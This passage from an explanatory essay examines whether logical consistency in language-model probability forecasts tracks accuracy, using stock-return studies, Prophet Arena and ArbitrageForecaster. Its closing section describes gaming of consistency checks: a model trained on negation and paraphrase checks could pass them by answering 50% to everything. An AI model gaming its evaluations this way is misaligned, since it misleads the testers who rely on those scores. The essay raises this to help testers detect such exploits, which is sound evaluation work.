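To get an approximate confidence interval, we can use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

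$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+0.914}{1-0.914}\approx 1.55.$$

For a rank correlation among 15 models, the standard error of $z$ is about $\sqrt{1.06/12}$, or 0.30. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.97 to 2.14, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.75 and 0.97.

That calculation treats the models as independent, but five are Claude models from Anthropic and five are from OpenAI. If the fifteen carried only as much information as eight independent models, the lower limit would fall to 0.57. The relationship would still be clear, but its strength would be much less certain.

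General ability is a less convincing explanation here than in the earlier study. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than newer and more capable models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for their detailed experiments partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data.

Memorized outcomes could have contributed to the correlation. The training data of several other models extend beyond the forecast dates, and a model that had memorized what the market did would be both accurate and perfectly coherent. Withholding the stocks' names makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the models were given the dates and the recent returns.

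### Part of the correlation is arithmetic

In the stock study, incoherence and the Brier score are both calculated from the same 14 forecasts. Incoherence guarantees some extra squared error, so some of the correlation would appear even if incoherence were unrelated to a model's other mistakes.

We can calculate a minimum for this effect. A guaranteed profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 forecasts is that far from any coherent set, so moving to the nearest coherent set would reduce the total squared error by at least $0.199^2$, or 0.040, however the events turn out. Averaged over the 14 events, that would lower Mistral Small's Brier score by at least 0.003. The effect could be larger. If every forecast were off by 0.199, the reduction would be 0.04, twice the difference between the best and worst Brier scores in the study.

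For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives a result close to zero, even if every forecast is off by the full 0.002. So incoherence itself could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the difference in accuracy between models.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range because nobody can predict a stock's next daily return well. Someone who gave the four ranges the probabilities of a standard bell curve (16%, 34%, 34% and 16%) would expect a Brier score of 0.205 if returns followed that curve. Most of every model's score therefore comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed, so a small difference in Brier score can represent a large difference in avoidable error.

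This makes accuracy hard to measure. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence (the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero), but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy. A coherence test can thus separate two models with far less data than an accuracy test. But for the 73 pairs with no clear difference in accuracy, the study can't confirm that the more coherent model was the better forecaster.

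Paleka and colleagues' correlations depend less on this arithmetic, because a forecaster could answer every original question perfectly and still fail the negation check by forecasting their opposites poorly.

### Two studies with little or no correlation

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a test that collects questions from the prediction market Kalshi before the outcomes are known. By October 2025 it covered 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport. One consistency score is the share of events in which the forecast probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to one, within a small tolerance. The other is how often neighbouring forecasts are in the right order in chains of outcomes, such as Bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 and above $220,000.

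Nearly every model scored well on consistency. On mutually exclusive outcomes, all 21 models with published scores were between 0.993 and 0.996. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest consistency score, 0.996, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of the group and worse than it would have been if the model had always predicted 50%.

Scores on the chains varied more, from 0.901 to 0.999. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest score, but its Brier score of 0.189 was better than those of 15 of the other 20 models. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between chain consistency and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.24, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.62. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1 raises the correlation only to 0.26.

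The way the questions were asked probably explains the high scores. In Prophet Arena, a model forecasts all the outcomes of an event from one shared set of information, which includes market prices. Those prices are already close to coherent, and a model that lists the chances of a win, a draw and a loss together can easily make them add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect when they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query. Its incoherence fell to about what rounding would produce.

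A consistency score can't rank systems that all pass. The weak correlation in Prophet Arena therefore doesn't contradict the stronger correlations from separate questions, but it shows that a tester needs checks that the systems sometimes fail. For the same reason, DeepSeek-R1's perfect-looking sums don't show whether its forecasts are accurate.

Raj and colleagues (2023) compared consistency between paraphrases with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. According to Paleka and colleagues, Raj's team found little to no correlation. We would expect this if many of the errors came from false beliefs that a model repeats under every wording, as GPT-NeoX-20B did on the same test.

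### When consistency should track accuracy

A simple model of error can account for both the strong and the weak results. Let $t$ be the best available probability of an event. A forecaster misjudges the event by $u$, and this mistake affects the forecasts for the event and its opposite equally. Each forecast also has a separate error, $v_1$ or $v_2$, due to wording or chance. The two forecasts are then

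$$a=t+u+v_1,\qquad b=1-t-u+v_2.$$

Their sum differs from one by $v_1+v_2$. The shared mistake $u$ has cancelled out, so the negation check measures only the separate errors.

If forecasters differ mainly in their separate errors, the less consistent ones will also be less accurate, but if they differ mainly in how well they understand the events, consistency will be only weakly related to accuracy. The balance between these two kinds of difference can vary with the subject, the models and the consistency check, so a correlation measured on daily stock returns may not apply to elections or wars.

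The same problem arises with distant events, for which testers most need a substitute for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues released a test of 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that will all have answers by the end of 2028. They hypothesise that the relationship they found will hold over longer horizons. Their evidence covers events that were resolved within a few months, and forecasters may make different kinds of mistakes when predicting several years ahead.

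Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The model's incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, more than three times the value for next-day returns. The questions described the target day differently, so the longer horizon may not be the only reason for the increase.

### From ranking systems to judging one forecast

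A correlation between consistency and accuracy across systems doesn't show that a single system's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones. Within one system, the inconsistent forecasts can even be the more accurate ones. For example, a system might answer 50% whenever it has no information, and so pass the negation check on those questions. On questions where it has more information, it would give other probabilities and sometimes fail the check.

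One of Andrews and Sarkar's experiments shows how this could happen. They gave GPT-OSS-120B the company's name and a news headline from before the market closed. This information might have helped the model forecast, but it made the model's answers significantly less coherent. Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. For example, incoherence rose sharply when the person asking said that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%.

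These experiments changed a single model's coherence by changing its instructions, so a fair comparison between systems has to give them all the same instructions. Even that may not be enough, because Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the models would rank in the same order under different instructions.

People who combine the forecasts of a human panel can use a similar idea, known as *coherence weighting*. They ask each person a few related questions and give less weight to those whose answers conflict. Suppose Anna gives an event 80% and its opposite 20%, while Ben gives 30% and 50%. The plain average for the event is 55%. If Ben's forecast counts half as much as Anna's because his answers don't add up to 100%, the average becomes about 63%.

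This weighting improves the result only if the more coherent members of that panel are also more accurate. A third person who answers 50% to both questions would receive full weight despite contributing no information. Adding some conditional questions would expose that person, for the same reason that such questions expose a hedging language model.

### Making a forecaster more consistent

Even if consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate, because consistent forecasts can still be far from the best available probabilities. Accurate forecasts, however, must be nearly consistent. If every forecast is within five percentage points of the best available probability, the forecasts for an event and its opposite must add up to between 90% and 110%.

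In the simple model of error, suppose the shared mistake $u$ and the separate errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The expected squared distance from the best probability is then $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. Averaging $a$ with $1-b$ makes the two forecasts exactly consistent and halves the part due to separate errors. The total falls to 0.015, so three-quarters of the avoidable error remains.

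Paleka and colleagues tested this kind of repair with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it does the following:

1. It writes related questions that fit one of the checks, such as the opposite of the original question.
2. It asks an ordinary forecaster for a probability for each question separately.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities that a bettor would use to make the largest guaranteed profit against those answers.
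4. It returns the new probability for the original question.

The resulting forecasts can still conflict. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining 50% and 60% into about 55%. It answers the first paraphrase by combining 60% and 70% into about 65%.

The researchers therefore applied the procedure repeatedly, using each round's output as the next round's input. After four rounds with paraphrases, a forecast combines five wordings with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 out of 16, on the log-odds scale. The forecast for the next wording also combines five wordings, and the two forecasts agree more closely largely because they have four of those wordings in common.

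They tried four versions with GPT-4o mini as the ordinary forecaster. The table gives results for the news questions. The first three columns of figures show the share of checks failed, and the fourth shows the average violation on the arbitrage metric over all ten checks.

| Version | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | Average violation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecaster | 43% | 27% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
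| Negation, four rounds | 9% | 17% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 44% | 3% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four rounds | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 53% | 18% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each version reduced failures on the checks it used. The negation version cut negation failures from 43% to 9%, but it failed the conditional check more often than before, and its average violation over all ten checks rose by half. Its Brier score also worsened by about 9%.

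The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions improved the Brier score by 5–6%, but the researchers don't consider the improvement reliable because the overall results were mixed. If the gains are real, a likely reason is that both versions combine several forecasts relevant to the same event, which reduces random error as averaging repeated runs does.

Negation may have done harm because GPT-4o mini was worse at forecasting the opposite of an event than the event itself, as Yuan and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. Combining the two forecasts would then have made the original one worse. A coherent repair is guaranteed to improve forecasts for the group of questions as a whole, but the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions.

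No version used all ten checks, so a broader repair might do better. Cost was one obstacle, because a single round with every check takes 49 model calls per question. The researchers estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o mini. Repeating some of the conditional checks would also create questions of the form "P, given Q given R", which have no basis in probability theory.

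### Training for accuracy or for consistency

Andrews describes a study in which Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for accurate forecasts. Although the training did not target consistency, the model's forecasts also had fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. This fits the idea that making a model more accurate also makes it more consistent.

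Evidence in the other direction is thinner. The work that Andrews reviews includes several attempts to train for consistency:

- Betz and Richardson (2023) trained language models on their own outputs, using artificial data, and made their probabilities more coherent.
- Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed adding rewards for consistency to a forecaster's training.
- Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to obey the rule that a present forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they would make after seeing more data. Violations became less common.

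These results show that training can reduce violations, but it may not also improve accuracy. The most direct evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who removed the penalty for incoherence from their model's training and found no significant loss of accuracy.

Consistency can improve accuracy when the rule contains information about what the system has to predict. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), also in Andrews' review, trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases by consumers with stable preferences. The model became substantially better at predicting real consumers' choices. A plausible reason is that real consumers are fairly consistent too, so the training taught the model something true about them. The negation rule contains no information about elections or share prices, because it holds whatever the outcome.

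Andrews nonetheless recommends adding penalties for inconsistency to other training, since developers can compute them without knowing the correct answers. He stresses that a system that satisfies every axiom has well-defined beliefs and aims, but that both could be terrible. Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy on questions with known outcomes would help to exclude terrible beliefs, and the consistency penalty could extend to questions whose outcomes are unknown.

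A system trained only on checks such as negation and paraphrase could pass them by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues warn of this kind of exploit and suggest drawing the checks at random from a wide range or having a second system write checks that the first is likely to fail. Andrews also proposes an adversary that designs new problems based on past failures.

Testers can look for this kind of exploitation by keeping some checks out of the training. In the ArbitrageForecaster experiment, testers who looked only at the negation score would have seen a large improvement and missed that the forecaster had become less consistent on the conditional check. Good results on the withheld checks would still not establish that the correlations measured earlier hold for the trained system, because those correlations came from systems that nobody had trained to pass such checks. A developer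 who trains for consistency therefore needs new outcomes to learn whether the system's consistency scores still predict its accuracy.
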